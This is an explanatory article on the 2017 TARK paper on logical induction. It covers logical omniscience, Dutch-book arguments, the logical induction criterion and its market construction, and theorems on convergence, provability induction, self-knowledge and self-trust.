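# "A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience" (TARK 2017): logical induction as a model of reasoners who do not know every consequence of what they know

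## What is the problem of logical omniscience, and what did the paper set out to do about it?

Logical omniscience is the assumption that a reasoner knows, or is certain of, every logical truth and every logical consequence of what it knows. The standard theories of knowledge and probability both make this assumption, but it isn't true of any actual reasoner. Someone can accept every axiom of arithmetic without knowing whether a given twenty-digit number is prime, even though the axioms determine the answer. Uncertainty about a claim that logic or computation already settles is called logical uncertainty. Unlike uncertainty about tomorrow's weather, it can be removed by thinking longer, without any new observation.

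In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) proposed a test for reasoners who do not know every consequence of what they know. Their reasoner assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises those probabilities each day, while a slow theorem prover runs in the background. They call the proposal a partial solution. The paper deals with probabilities, but the problem is easier to see with plain knowledge.

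### Knowledge

Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, represents what an agent knows by the situations, called possible worlds, that the agent cannot rule out. The agent knows a statement p, written Kp, if p is true in all of these worlds.

Ann draws a card from a pack of four. Two of the cards have the number 8,051 on the front and two have 8,053, and each pair has one red back and one blue back. This gives four possible worlds, one for each card Ann might be holding. She reads 8,051 on the front and cannot see the back, so two worlds remain. In the model, Ann knows whatever is true in both of them. She knows that the number is 8,051 but not whether the back is red, which matches common sense. But 8,051 is 83 × 97, so "the number is not prime" is also true in both worlds. The model therefore implies that Ann knows her number is not prime as soon as she reads the card, without any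 factoring.

The example generalises because of two principles that hold in every model of this sort. One is the distribution axiom:

K(p→q) → (Kp→Kq)

If Ann knows p and knows that p implies q, then she knows q. Both p and p→q are true in every world she cannot rule out, so q is true in those worlds too. The other principle is that she knows every theorem, since a theorem is true in all worlds, including the ones she cannot rule out.

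Together they make knowledge closed under consequence. Suppose c follows from a and b, and Ann knows both. Then a→(b→c) is a theorem, so she knows it. One use of the axiom gives K(b→c) and another gives Kc. This holds however long the proof is, so c could be a result that takes a thousand pages to derive. The problem has no easy fix. One extra world is enough to represent Ann's ignorance about the back of the card, but representing her ignorance about q would require a world where 8,051 is prime, which is impossible.

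### Probability

Using probabilities to express degrees of confidence doesn't avoid the problem, because the laws of probability also assume logical omniscience. If A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B), because B is true in every case where A is. Garrabrant and colleagues apply this to the claim φ that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7.

Suppose the digit is a 7. Then a finite calculation proves φ from the axioms of arithmetic. Any statement implies a provable one, so "1+1=2" implies φ, and Pr(1+1=2) ≤ Pr(φ). Since Pr(1+1=2) is 1, Pr(φ) must also be 1. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning applies to the negation of φ, and Pr(φ) is 0. So a coherent reasoner, meaning one whose beliefs obey the laws of probability across logically related sentences, must assign φ a probability of 0 or 1, even before doing the calculation, when the sensible probability is about 10%.

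Garrabrant and colleagues trace the problem back at least to a 1950 book by the statistician I. J. Good. One fix, which they attribute to the philosopher Ian Hacking and others, is to impose the inequality only once somebody has proved the implication. That removes the contradiction, but it gives a mathematician with a hunch no guidance on what probability to assign before there is a proof.

The paper opens with two conjectures that had a good deal of evidence but no proof in 2017. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeros of a function that governs how primes are distributed among the whole numbers. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2.

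The Riemann hypothesis is no longer an example of the problem. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with the help of Anthropic's AI system Claude (Yates, *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is some 17 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct. A logically omniscient reasoner would have been certain of the hypothesis in 1859, when Riemann posed it.

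The twin prime conjecture was still open at the start of December 2026, when theHigherGeometer (2026), who writes about mathematics on Mastodon, suggested it as a candidate for the hardest open problem that is easy to explain. In 2013 Yitang Zhang proved that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other, and by 2014 other mathematicians had cut that figure to 246. In September 2026 the OpenAI researcher Weijie Su lowered it to 186 with the help of AI, according to an interview with him, *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读* (韩, 2026). Su still thinks the conjecture is a long way from a solution, because the method behind all these bounds runs into a structural barrier before it reaches a gap of 2. His judgement is about how near a proof is, which is a separate question from how likely the conjecture is to be true.

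Garrabrant and colleagues ask how much Zhang's theorem (Z) should have raised anyone's confidence in the twin prime conjecture (T). Bayes' theorem is the usual tool for such questions, and for a coherent reasoner it gives the answer "not at all". Z follows from the axioms, so Pr(Z) was already 1 before Zhang proved it. Then Pr(T | Z) = Pr(T and Z) / Pr(Z) = Pr(T), so conditioning on Z leaves the probability of T unchanged. Pr(T) itself has to be 1 if T is provable and 0 if it is refutable. It can lie in between only if the axioms neither prove nor refute T.

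### Dutch books

A defender of orthodox probability could reply that ideal rationality requires this, and that people fall short of it. The traditional argument for that reply uses a Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable at the reasoner's own odds but together guarantee the reasoner a loss. Suppose someone thinks rain tomorrow is 60% likely and no rain is also 60% likely. They will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. A bookie who sells them both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1, so they lose 20 cents whatever the weather. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and later writers used arguments of this kind to support the laws of probability.

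The argument is too strong. On de Finetti's version, a bookie needs only one logical fact that the reasoner lacks, an observation Garrabrant and colleagues credit to the philosopher Ellery Eells. In the example of the digit of π, the reasoner prices φ at 10 cents on the dollar, and the bookie has calculated the digit. If it is a 7, the bookie buys a $1 ticket on φ for 10 cents, and the reasoner is certain to lose 90 cents. If it is not, the bookie sells the reasoner a ticket for 10 cents that cannot pay.

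A bookie who has peeked at a tossed coin can also win money, but that is not a Dutch book, because the coin could have landed the other way and the reasoner would then have won. The digit could not have been different, so a bookie who profits from knowing it does have a Dutch book. By this standard, only a logically omniscient reasoner is safe from a Dutch book, and not having computed a digit of π is the same sort of failing as the muddle about the rain. That seems a poor account of rationality, and Garrabrant and colleagues call the standard "implausibly strong".

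Hacking and Eells both wanted a weaker standard, hoping that a reasoner only roughly safe from bookies would still reason well. The conference paper takes up that idea by treating the reasoner's probabilities as market prices and limiting the bookies to betting strategies that a computer can work out in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps needed on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

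### The paper

Scott Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that works on the safety of advanced AI. The paper condenses *Logical Induction*, a much longer work that the same five posted in 2016 and that contains the proofs. The short version appeared at TARK (Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge), a conference that met for the sixteenth time on 24–26 July 2017, in Liverpool. It is on pages 221–235 of volume 251 of the *Electronic Proceedings in Theoretical Computer Science*.

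TARK is a small interdisciplinary meeting, held every two years, where computer scientists, economists, philosophers, linguists and psychologists discuss reasoning about knowledge. It was a natural place for this paper, since epistemic logicians have worried about omniscient agents for decades. In *Proceedings Sixteenth Conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge*, the programme chair, Lang (2017), reported a record 91 submissions, of which the committee accepted 18 as talks and 19 as posters with a short presentation. It is unclear whether the logical induction paper was a talk or a poster, because TARK 2017's *Accepted Papers* lists it without separating the two, and MIRI (2017) wrote only that it had "presented" the work.

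Garrabrant and colleagues say their motive comes from AI design. They expect practical systems that reason about programs, or about their own beliefs and effects on the world, to rely on heuristics. They think such systems will be easier to make reliable if scientists can relate the heuristics to theoretical algorithms that are known to behave well.

### Twelve desiderata

Before giving their own criterion, Garrabrant and colleagues collect twelve properties that earlier writers had wanted from a reasoner under logical uncertainty. The list below keeps their numbering but groups the properties by subject.

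| Group | Desideratum | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Computability | 1. Computable approximability | A program can produce the probabilities and refine them over time |
| Coherence | 2. Coherence in the limit | The beliefs that the reasoner approaches over time are logically consistent |
| | 3. Approximate coherence | The beliefs along the way are roughly consistent too |
| | 9. Approximate Bayesianism | The reasoner has conditional probabilities, and they roughly obey Bayes' theorem |
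| Learning | 4. Learning of statistical patterns | Lacking better information, the reasoner goes by how often similar claims are true |
| | 5. Calibration | Of the claims to which the reasoner gives probability p, a share of about p are true |
| | 6. Non-dogmatism | The reasoner holds no extreme beliefs about mathematics without a basis in proof |
| | 7. Uniform non-dogmatism | Every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list gets a non-zero probability |
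| | 8. Universal inductivity | Given enough time, the reasoner predicts about as well as any member of a very wide class of predictors |
| Self-knowledge and self-trust | 10. Self-knowledge | A reasoner who knows something also knows that she knows it |
| | 11. Self-trust | The reasoner expects her later beliefs about a hard problem to be more accurate than her present ones |
| Inexploitability | 12. Approximate inexploitability | Nobody can run a Dutch book against the reasoner in practice |

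The argument about π shows that nobody can be fully coherent and unsure of a digit at the same time. The desiderata avoid this conflict by requiring full coherence only in the limit, after endless thought. Before then, under desideratum 4, a good reasoner gives about 10% probability to "the nth digit of π is a 7" for large n, provided there is no efficient way to guess such digits.

Non-dogmatism matters because Bayes' theorem updates a probability by multiplying it, so a probability of 0 can never rise. The uniform version, which Garrabrant and colleagues trace to a 2012 paper by Abram Demski, extends this protection to theories with infinitely many axioms, such as standard arithmetic. Without it, a reasoner could give a positive probability to the first ten axioms together, to the first hundred, and so on, yet let those probabilities shrink towards zero, in effect treating arithmetic as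 a whole as impossible. Desideratum 7 requires them to stay above some fixed positive number.

Universal inductivity, the most technical desideratum, concerns semimeasures, which are ways of spreading probability over sequences of 0s and 1s that may leave some of the probability unassigned. The reasoner must dominate every semimeasure that a program can approximate from below. This means that for each such semimeasure, the reasoner gives every finite sequence, however long, at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability the semimeasure gives it.

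Garrabrant and colleagues say that their reasoners, called logical inductors, satisfy all twelve desiderata. They designed logical inductors to meet only the first and the last, and say that the other ten follow. Several of the ten are worded loosely ("approximately", "well-calibrated"), so their precise meaning depends largely on the theorem behind each.

Computability and inexploitability are each easy to achieve alone but hard to achieve together. A program that gives every sentence a probability of one half is computable, but a bettor can get rich by repeatedly buying theorems from it at 50 cents. A logically omniscient reasoner can't be exploited this way, but no program can compute its probabilities for a theory as strong as arithmetic. Some of the other ten properties can be expected to follow from inexploitability, because a reasoner without them would lose money to bettors. For example,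 if a reasoner keeps pricing claims at 80 cents when only 60% of them turn out true, it is badly calibrated, and anyone who notices can profit by selling it those claims.

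## How does the logical induction criterion work?

The criterion requires that no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money at the reasoner's own prices while risking only a limited amount. The conference paper defines some of these terms only roughly, and says it is "glossing over details" about what winning unlimited money means. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives the exact definitions.

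### Prices and proofs

A pricing is a computable function that gives every sentence of the formal language a rational number from 0 to 1. This number is both the price in dollars of a share in the sentence and the probability the reasoner assigns to the sentence. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false.

A market is a computable sequence of pricings P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, one for each day. A single reasoner sets the prices and must buy or sell as many shares as anyone wants at that day's price.

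Garrabrant and colleagues picture the market as a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day. This separates what the reasoner believes from what the reasoner could work out. Most people know at once that 1+1+1+1 is even, but they have to count when the sum is much longer. Their belief that the longer sum is even is the number in today's column for that sentence, and counting can change the number in tomorrow's column.

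A deductive process is a computable sequence of finite sets of sentences, D₁, D₂, D₃ and so on, each containing the one before. Dₙ is everything proved by day n. In the standard example, Dₙ is the set of theorems of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that have a proof of at most n characters.

### Plausible worlds

Many shares will be in sentences that nobody has proved or refuted yet, so the definition needs a way to value them in the meantime. The full paper values these shares using worlds. A world is any assignment of "true" or "false" to all the sentences, even a mathematically impossible one.

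The criterion uses only propositionally consistent worlds, which follow the logical rules for "and", "or", "not" and "if". If φ is true in such a world, then "not φ" is false, and "φ and ψ" is true exactly when both parts are. These rules don't cover the internal structure of statements that begin "for every number" or "there is a number", so a world can assign those any truth value. PC(Dₙ), the set of worlds still plausible on day n, consists of the propositionally consistent worlds in which every sentence in Dₙ is true.

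The plausible worlds can include impossible ones where 8,051 is prime, which are needed to represent Ann's ignorance about her card. "8,051 is prime" is a claim about all possible factors, so the rules for "and" and "not" do not settle it, and worlds where it is true stay plausible until the deductive process lists something that excludes them. A program can also check whether the part of a world that matters for a given trade fits the finite list Dₙ, but no program can check in general whether it is consistent with all of arithmetic.

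### Traders

A trader is a sequence of trading strategies T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, one for each day. The strategy for day n names finitely many sentences and gives a formula for how many shares of each to buy. A negative number means selling, and a trader can sell shares it does not own.

The formulas can use any price from that day or earlier. They can combine prices and rational numbers by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two quantities, and dividing by a quantity that is at least 1. Each strategy also includes a cash term that offsets the cost of the shares, so every trade is worth zero at that day's prices.

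One example strategy in the full paper compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ". If the prices differ by δ dollars, the strategy buys δ shares of the cheaper sentence and sells δ shares of the more expensive one. Suppose φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 50. The trader buys a tenth of a share of φ for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share of "not not φ" for 5. The two sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, so the payoffs cancel and the trader gains 1 cent.

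A trader is efficiently computable if a program, given n, can write out Tₙ in a number of steps bounded by a polynomial in n. The time allowed therefore grows each day, but only polynomially. The program only has to write the formula within this limit, and doesn't have to calculate the prices that go into it. The framework doesn't depend on the choice of polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a stricter limit, such as n² steps, would give "dumber" reasoners that run faster.

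### Exploitation

After day n, a trader's holdings are the sum of all its trades so far, T₁(P) + T₂(P) + … + Tₙ(P), where P stands for the market's prices. The holdings consist of some cash, possibly negative, and some shares. A world W gives them a definite value, because W makes each share worth either $1 or nothing. The trader exploits the market, relative to the deductive process, if the set of all the values

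W(T₁(P) + T₂(P) + … + Tₙ(P)), for every day n and every world W in PC(Dₙ),

has a lower bound but no upper bound. So there is some fixed sum, perhaps $100, such that the trader is never down by more than that in any world still plausible at the time. There is no such limit on how far it can be up.

A market satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process if no efficiently computable trader exploits the market relative to that process. Such a market is called a logical inductor.

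The criterion, as *Math for AI safety* (2026) states it, is that no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit. Profit here includes gains on paper. The trader's losses must have a limit that holds in every plausible world, but for any given sum, its gains need to exceed that sum in only one plausible world.

In the full paper's first example, the market always prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents, and a trader buys one share a day. Suppose the deductive process first lists "1+1=2" on day 100. Until then, the sentence is false in some plausible worlds, and the shares are worthless in those worlds.

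| After day | Total paid | Lowest plausible net value | Highest plausible net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| 99 | $49.50 | −$49.50 | +$49.50 |
| 100 | $50 | +$50 | +$50 |
| 1,000 | $500 | +$500 | +$500 |

The trader is never down by more than $49.50, and from day 100 it gains 50 cents a day in every plausible world, so it exploits the market. Since the trader is also easy to compute, the market is not a logical inductor.

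If the deductive process never settled the sentence, then after n days of the same purchases the trader would have gained n × 50 cents in some plausible worlds and lost the same amount in others. Its losses would therefore have no limit either. The lower bound also excludes traders who profit on every round of bets but keep raising the stakes, buying 10 shares, then 100, then 1,000.

The second example has two sentences, φ and ψ, where arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither alone. A trader buys 10 shares of φ at 20 cents and 10 shares of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. At first there may be plausible worlds where both are false and the trader has lost the $5. Once the deductive process lists "φ or ψ", at least one of them is true in every remaining world, so the shares are worth at least $10. The trader is then at least $5 ahead, and if it can keep buying at those prices, it exploits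 the market.

Arithmetic leaves many sentences undecided, but the reasoner's prices for them should still fit together. Suppose the prices of an undecided sentence and its negation add up to 50 cents. A trader can profit by buying both without knowing what the sentence means, because exactly one of them is true, and worth a dollar, in each plausible world. Neither sentence will ever appear on the list of theorems, so a trader who had to wait for a proof would never collect. Valuing the holdings by plausible worlds counts the gain anyway.

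### The weaker Dutch book condition

In the classical argument, a reasoner is at fault if any bookie, however knowledgeable, could offer bets that guarantee the reasoner a loss. The logical induction criterion considers only efficient bookies, whose strategies a program can write out in polynomial time. It also changes how much the reasoner must lose to be at fault. Yuan (2016) explains in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* that an efficient bookie must not be able to make arbitrarily large amounts of money unless it is willing to take arbitrarily large risks.

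The bookie who has calculated the 87,653rd digit of π corresponds to an efficient trader with that digit written into its program. If the digit is a 7, the trader can buy a share in that claim for 10 cents and gain 90 cents. The criterion allows this because the reasoner's loss is finite. But if the price stayed at 10 cents forever, the trader could buy another share every day and gain without limit. So the reasoner can be unsure of this digit for any finite time, but not permanently.

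A reasoner can also remain unsure of theorems in general, as long as new ones keep coming that are too hard for the traders. Suppose that on day n the reasoner has to price a claim about a digit of π too far out to calculate in polynomial time. MIRI's *New paper*, the announcement of the result, uses the digit at position Ackermann(n,n), which grows far faster than any exponential. A trader with unlimited computing power could work out each digit and always bet on the right side. An efficient trader can store only finitely many of the answers in its program, so it needs a shortcut for the rest. If there isn't one, it cannot beat a price of 10 cents, even though logic settles every claim. The nth digit of π would be a poor choice for day n, since a program can calculate it in polynomial time.

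This seems a more reasonable standard than de Finetti's. A reasoner fails it by missing a pattern that an efficient program could have found and used indefinitely, but can meet it without knowing facts that take too long to compute. The reasoner can also be badly wrong on any particular day. A trader can only trade a finite amount each day, so even wildly wrong prices on the first million days would lose the reasoner only a finite sum.

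### Continuity

The number of shares a trader buys must vary continuously with the prices. This is required because the reasoner has to set prices that leave the traders little to gain, while the traders base their trades on those same prices.

Suppose a trader could buy one share of φ whenever its price is below 50 cents and sell one share otherwise. It would buy at 49.9 cents and gain about 50 cents if φ is true, but sell at 50 cents and gain 50 cents if φ is false. No price protects the reasoner from a loss both when φ is true and when it is false. If φ is the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents", the trader profits whatever the price is.

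A continuous version of this trader might buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and shift steadily from buying to selling in between. At exactly 50 cents it does nothing, so the reasoner can post that price and lose nothing. This range can be very narrow, so requiring continuity is a fairly mild restriction. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret it as giving traders only finite-precision access to the prices.

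*Defensive forecasting* (2005) proves a similar, earlier result about a betting game. In each round, a player called Skeptic announces a continuous function that gives the bet Skeptic would make at each possible probability, and then a player called Forecaster announces a probability. Forecaster can always stop Skeptic's capital from growing. If there is a probability at which Skeptic would not bet, Forecaster announces it. If Skeptic would bet on the event at every probability, Forecaster announces 1, since a ticket that costs $1 and pays at most $1 cannot make a profit. If Skeptic would bet against the event at every probability, Forecaster announces 0.

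### The construction

The main theorem is that for every deductive process there is a computable market that satisfies the criterion. The conference paper states the theorem without proof, but the full paper proves it with an explicit algorithm, which first finds a way to defeat any single trader and then combines all the efficient traders into one.

To defeat a single trader, the reasoner needs prices at which that trader gains almost nothing. The trader's strategy for the day names finitely many sentences. Given any list of prices for these sentences, an adjustment raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy at those prices, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell. The adjustment then replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any result below 0 with 0. It is continuous because the trader's formulas are, so Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees that it leaves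 at least one list of prices unchanged.

At those prices, any sentence the trader buys must already be priced at $1, or the adjustment would have raised its price, and any sentence the trader sells must already be priced at $0. Neither trade can make money in any world. The exact prices may be irrational numbers, so the algorithm searches through lists of rational prices until it finds one where the trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n in any world. Over all time, the trader gains at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar.

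Next, the algorithm needs a list of all the efficient traders. No program can determine in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the algorithm lists every pair of a program and a polynomial. It runs each program for the number of steps given by the paired polynomial, and if the program hasn't output a valid strategy by then, the algorithm treats the result as no trade. The resulting list includes every efficient trader and only efficient traders.

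When the algorithm adds the traders' trades together, one trader's losses could cancel another's gains. To prevent this, it gives each trader a budget and scales down any trade that could make the trader's losses exceed it. For example, suppose a trader with a $10 budget is already down $8 in some plausible world, and its next trade could lose another $4 there. It has $2 left in that world, so the algorithm halves the trade. The algorithm doesn't change the trades of a trader that would never exceed its budget. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses by definition, so some whole-dollar budget is large enough to cover them.

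The combined trader, which the full paper calls the trading firm, includes every trader on the list at every whole-dollar budget. The firm multiplies the trades of the kth trader with a budget of b dollars by 1/2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. The kth trader joins on day k, so the firm runs only finitely many traders on any one day. With these weights, the firm can never lose more than $2 in total.

Suppose the third trader on the list exploits the market on a $5 budget. Its weight in the firm is 1/2⁸, or 1/256, so the firm's holdings are always worth at least 1/256 of that trader's holdings, minus $2. Because 1/256 of an unlimited gain is still unlimited, the firm exploits the market too.

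Each day the algorithm computes the firm's strategy from the earlier prices and then posts prices at which the firm gains almost nothing. The firm never makes more than $1 in total, so it does not exploit the market. If any efficient trader exploited the market, the firm would too. Therefore no efficient trader does, and the market is a logical inductor.

*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) uses a variant of this argument. In it, a trader that could exploit the prices would make up a growing share of the combined trades, and one that kept losing would go bankrupt before it could ruin the rest.

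### Cost

The reasoner in this construction has to do much more computing than the traders it defeats. Oscar Cunningham pointed out in a comment on Yuan's post that the trading firm is not efficient, even though every trader on the list is. The firm runs more and more traders over time, and no single polynomial limits all their running times.

Finding the prices is also extremely slow. The algorithm tries one list of rational prices after another, and for each list it checks the firm's gain under every combination of truth values for the sentences involved. With 50 sentences there are about 10¹⁵ combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" but do not specify it, because it depends heavily on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the rational numbers. In its announcement, MIRI described the algorithm as "theoretical rather than practical".

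A logical inductor's price for a provable sentence eventually approaches $1. The full paper proves that, for a theory like arithmetic, no computable function can give, for every provable sentence and every level below $1, a day by which the price will have passed that level. If one could, a program could decide whether any given sentence is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the price misses one of these deadlines. It would eventually find a proof if the sentence is provable and a missed deadline if it isn't, because the price of an unprovable sentence settles below $1. But no program can decide provability in arithmetic, so the deadlines cannot be computable. This holds for every logical inductor, so a faster algorithm would not remove the difficulty.

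Useful estimates may still be possible for narrower classes of sentences, or for how much sooner the prices settle when the reasoner spends more time on each day's calculation. The full paper does not resolve that trade-off. Four years later, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) noted that the theory still gave no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner would need for various tasks.

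## What does the paper establish, and what does it leave to the full paper?

The conference paper states eleven theorems about what logical inductors come to believe. The theorems hold for every logical inductor, provided the background theory is consistent and can describe computer programs. Most of the proofs describe an efficient trader that could exploit any market without the property being proved.

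### Prices in the limit

The first theorem, convergence, is that the price of each sentence settles to a limit. If the price of φ kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy a share at 40 cents, sell it at 60, and gain 20 cents on every cycle. Because the trader never holds more than one share, its possible losses are limited while its gains are not, so it exploits the market.

This trader starts and stops buying abruptly, which the continuity rule forbids. Garrabrant and colleagues give a continuous version in the full paper. With these figures, it would start buying below 45 cents and own a whole share by 40, then start selling above 55 and own nothing by 60. It gains at least 10 cents a cycle, which is still enough. The trader's program contains these figures, but nobody has to know them in advance, since the criterion covers every efficient trader.

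The limiting prices are also coherent. Theorems end up at $1 and refutable sentences at $0, and if φ and ψ cannot both be true, the limiting price of "φ or ψ" is the sum of their limiting prices. Suppose the prices settled at 30 cents for φ, 40 for ψ and 60 for "φ or ψ". Once the deductive process excludes the worlds where φ and ψ are both true, a trader can sell a share of each for 70 cents in total and buy a share of "φ or ψ" for 60. The payoffs cancel in every plausible world, so the trader gains 10 cents a day. Abram Demski published an algorithm in 2012 that is also coherent in the limit, so this property was not new.

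Non-dogmatism is the theorem that a sentence's limiting price is below $1 unless the theory proves it, and above $0 unless the theory refutes it. The trader used to prove this appears only in the full paper. It has $1 to spend, and buys one share of φ for at most 50 cents, another for at most 25, another for at most 12.5, and so on. If the price sank towards $0, the trader would buy unlimited shares for $1. If the theory never refutes φ, each of those shares is always worth $1 in some plausible world.

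The last theorem about limits is that the limiting prices dominate the universal semimeasure, an idealised predictor of sequences of 0s and 1s. With endless time, a logical inductor could therefore also predict observations that its axioms leave open.

### Provability induction

The provability induction theorem shows that logical inductors can learn to assign high prices to theorems before their proofs appear. This is harder than being right about theorems in the limit. As Garrabrant and colleagues point out, a reasoner could manage that by pricing every sentence at $0 and raising the price to $1 when a proof appears.

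Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be a sequence of theorems, and suppose a program can write out φₙ in a number of steps polynomial in n. Then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n → ∞.

For a sequence of refutable sentences, the price tends to 0 instead. The program has to write the sentences quickly, but their proofs can be any length.

The full paper's example is a slow program, prg, that outputs 0, 1 or 2 for every input, although the theory cannot prove this in general. Let φₙ be the sentence "prg(n) is 0, 1 or 2". Each φₙ is a theorem, because running prg on n until it stops proves it. Suppose the deductive process needs 10ⁿ days to prove φₙ. Then it lists φ₂₀ on day 10²⁰, while provability induction concerns the price of φ₂₀ on day 20.

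To see why the theorem holds, suppose the price of φₙ on day n were below 90 cents for infinitely many n. A trader could buy one share at such a price, wait for the deductive process to list the sentence, gain at least 10 cents, and repeat. It never holds more than one unproved share, so it never risks more than $1, while its total gain grows without limit. The price can therefore be below 90 cents for only finitely many n. The same argument works for 99 cents, or any other level below $1.

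Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who tried to verify results that Srinivasa Ramanujan had found but not proved. After checking enough of them, Hardy could trust new claims whose proofs were far beyond him. The comparison holds only for a Ramanujan who makes finitely many mistakes, because the theorem covers only sequences of theorems.

The theorem also gives no rate of convergence. For every margin there is a day N after which the price of φₙ on day n stays within that margin of $1, but the full paper puts "no requirements" on how large N may be. The proof needs only a trader that puts weak pressure on prices. If it buys φ₂₀ on day 20, it waits until day 10²⁰ for its 10 cents and ignores every bargain in between. A cleverer trader would profit sooner. So provability induction does not imply that φ₂₀ has a high price on day 20, or that φ₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀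 has one on day 1,000,000.

The conference paper omits a theorem, closure under finite perturbations, that makes this limitation exact. Changing a logical inductor's prices on finitely many days, for example by setting every price on day 23 to 0, yields another logical inductor. So no theorem about all logical inductors can guarantee a sensible price on any particular day.

### Programs that halt

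Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. But if an efficient method generates programs that all halt, a logical inductor's price for "the nth program halts" on day n tends to $1. This is a case of provability induction, since running a program until it halts proves that it halts.

Even if none of the programs halts, the theory may be unable to prove that they run forever. When it can't prove this for a given program, non-dogmatism keeps the limiting price of "this program halts" above 0, so the reasoner never becomes certain that the program runs forever. But for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the price on day n of "the nth program halts within f(n) steps" tends to 0, so the reasoner stops expecting the programs to halt within any time it can specify.

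One program of this kind searches for a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic. If the axioms are consistent, the reasoner learns to expect that no proof of up to f(n) symbols reaches a contradiction. The reasoner's limiting price for "arithmetic is consistent", which covers proofs of every length, is strictly between $0 and $1, because the axioms neither prove nor refute that sentence.

### Self-knowledge

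A computation produces the reasoner's prices, and the theory can describe computations, so some sentences are about the prices themselves. Given a sequence of sentences φₙ and two bounds, such as 60 and 80 cents, one such sentence for each day n is "today's price of φₙ is between 60 and 80 cents". Its price on day n tends to $1 if the price of φₙ that day is inside the bounds by a small margin, and to $0 if the price of φₙ is outside them by that margin. The margin can shrink towards zero as n grows, but the theorem does not determine what happens when a price is almost exactly on a bound.

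Let χₙ be the self-referential sentence "the price of this sentence on day n is below p". This is a market version of the liar paradox, the puzzle about the sentence "this sentence is false". A high price makes χₙ false and a low price makes it true. The theorem is that the price of χₙ on day n tends to p as n grows.

Suppose p is 80 cents. If the price were below 79 cents on infinitely many days, the sentences for those days would all be true, and a trader could keep buying them and gain at least 21 cents on each. If it were above 81 cents on infinitely many days, those sentences would be false, and a trader could keep selling them. The price must therefore approach 80 cents. Each χₙ is still true or false, depending on which side of 80 cents the price falls, but the difference is too small for traders with limited precision to use. In the long run, no efficient trader can find a bias in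 a price of 80 cents. After day n, anyone can compute that day's price, so the price of χₙ later goes to $0 or $1.

### Self-trust

A reasoner should not expect her beliefs to move in a particular direction. If she knows that tomorrow's evidence will convince her that Miss Scarlet is the murderer, she should be convinced already. Logical inductors approximately satisfy this condition. The gap between the price of φₙ on day n and the price the reasoner expects it to have on a later day f(n), such as 2n or 2ⁿ, tends to zero as n grows.

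A reasoner can meet the condition without trusting her future self. Suppose she gives φ a probability of 50%, and is sure that by next year she will have worked out whether φ is true and will believe the opposite. Her expected future probability is also 50%, so she meets the condition.

In logic, a system would express trust in itself by proving "if I can prove φ, then φ is true" for every φ. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem implies that no consistent system as strong as arithmetic can do this. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore replace proof with confidence, and first consider the condition

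Pr_now(φ | Pr_later(φ) > p) ≳ p,

where ≳ means "at least, up to an error that vanishes over time". If the reasoner learns that she will later give φ a probability above p, she should now give it at least p.

Logical inductors do not satisfy this condition, and a good reasoner shouldn't. Let χ be the sentence "Pr_later(χ) is below p". If we assume that the later probability is above p, χ is false, so the left side is about 0. The present reasoner can do better than her later self because this assumption gives her exact information about the later probability.

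The repaired version blurs the threshold. It uses a weight w that is 0 if the later price is p or less, 1 if the later price is at least p + δ, and rises in a straight line in between. The self-trust theorem is that, for any such sequence of sentences,

E_now(1(φ) × w) ≳ p × E_now(w),

where E_now is the reasoner's present expectation and 1(φ) is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false.

Suppose p is 0.8 and the reasoner sees a 20% chance that the later price of χ will be slightly above 80 cents. With a sharp threshold, w would then be 1, so the right side would be 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The left side would be 0, because χ is false whenever w is positive. If the threshold is instead one cent wide, and the later price exceeds 80 cents by at most a hundredth of a cent, then w is at most 0.01 and the right side is at most 0.0016. As the later price gets closer to 80 cents, the right side tends to 0,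 the value of the left side.

For an ordinary sentence whose later price is well above p, w is 1 and the blurring makes no difference. The theorem is weaker than desideratum 11, which is that a reasoner should expect her later beliefs to be more accurate. It shows that she defers to a high later probability when she learns it only approximately.

### From the full paper to the conference paper

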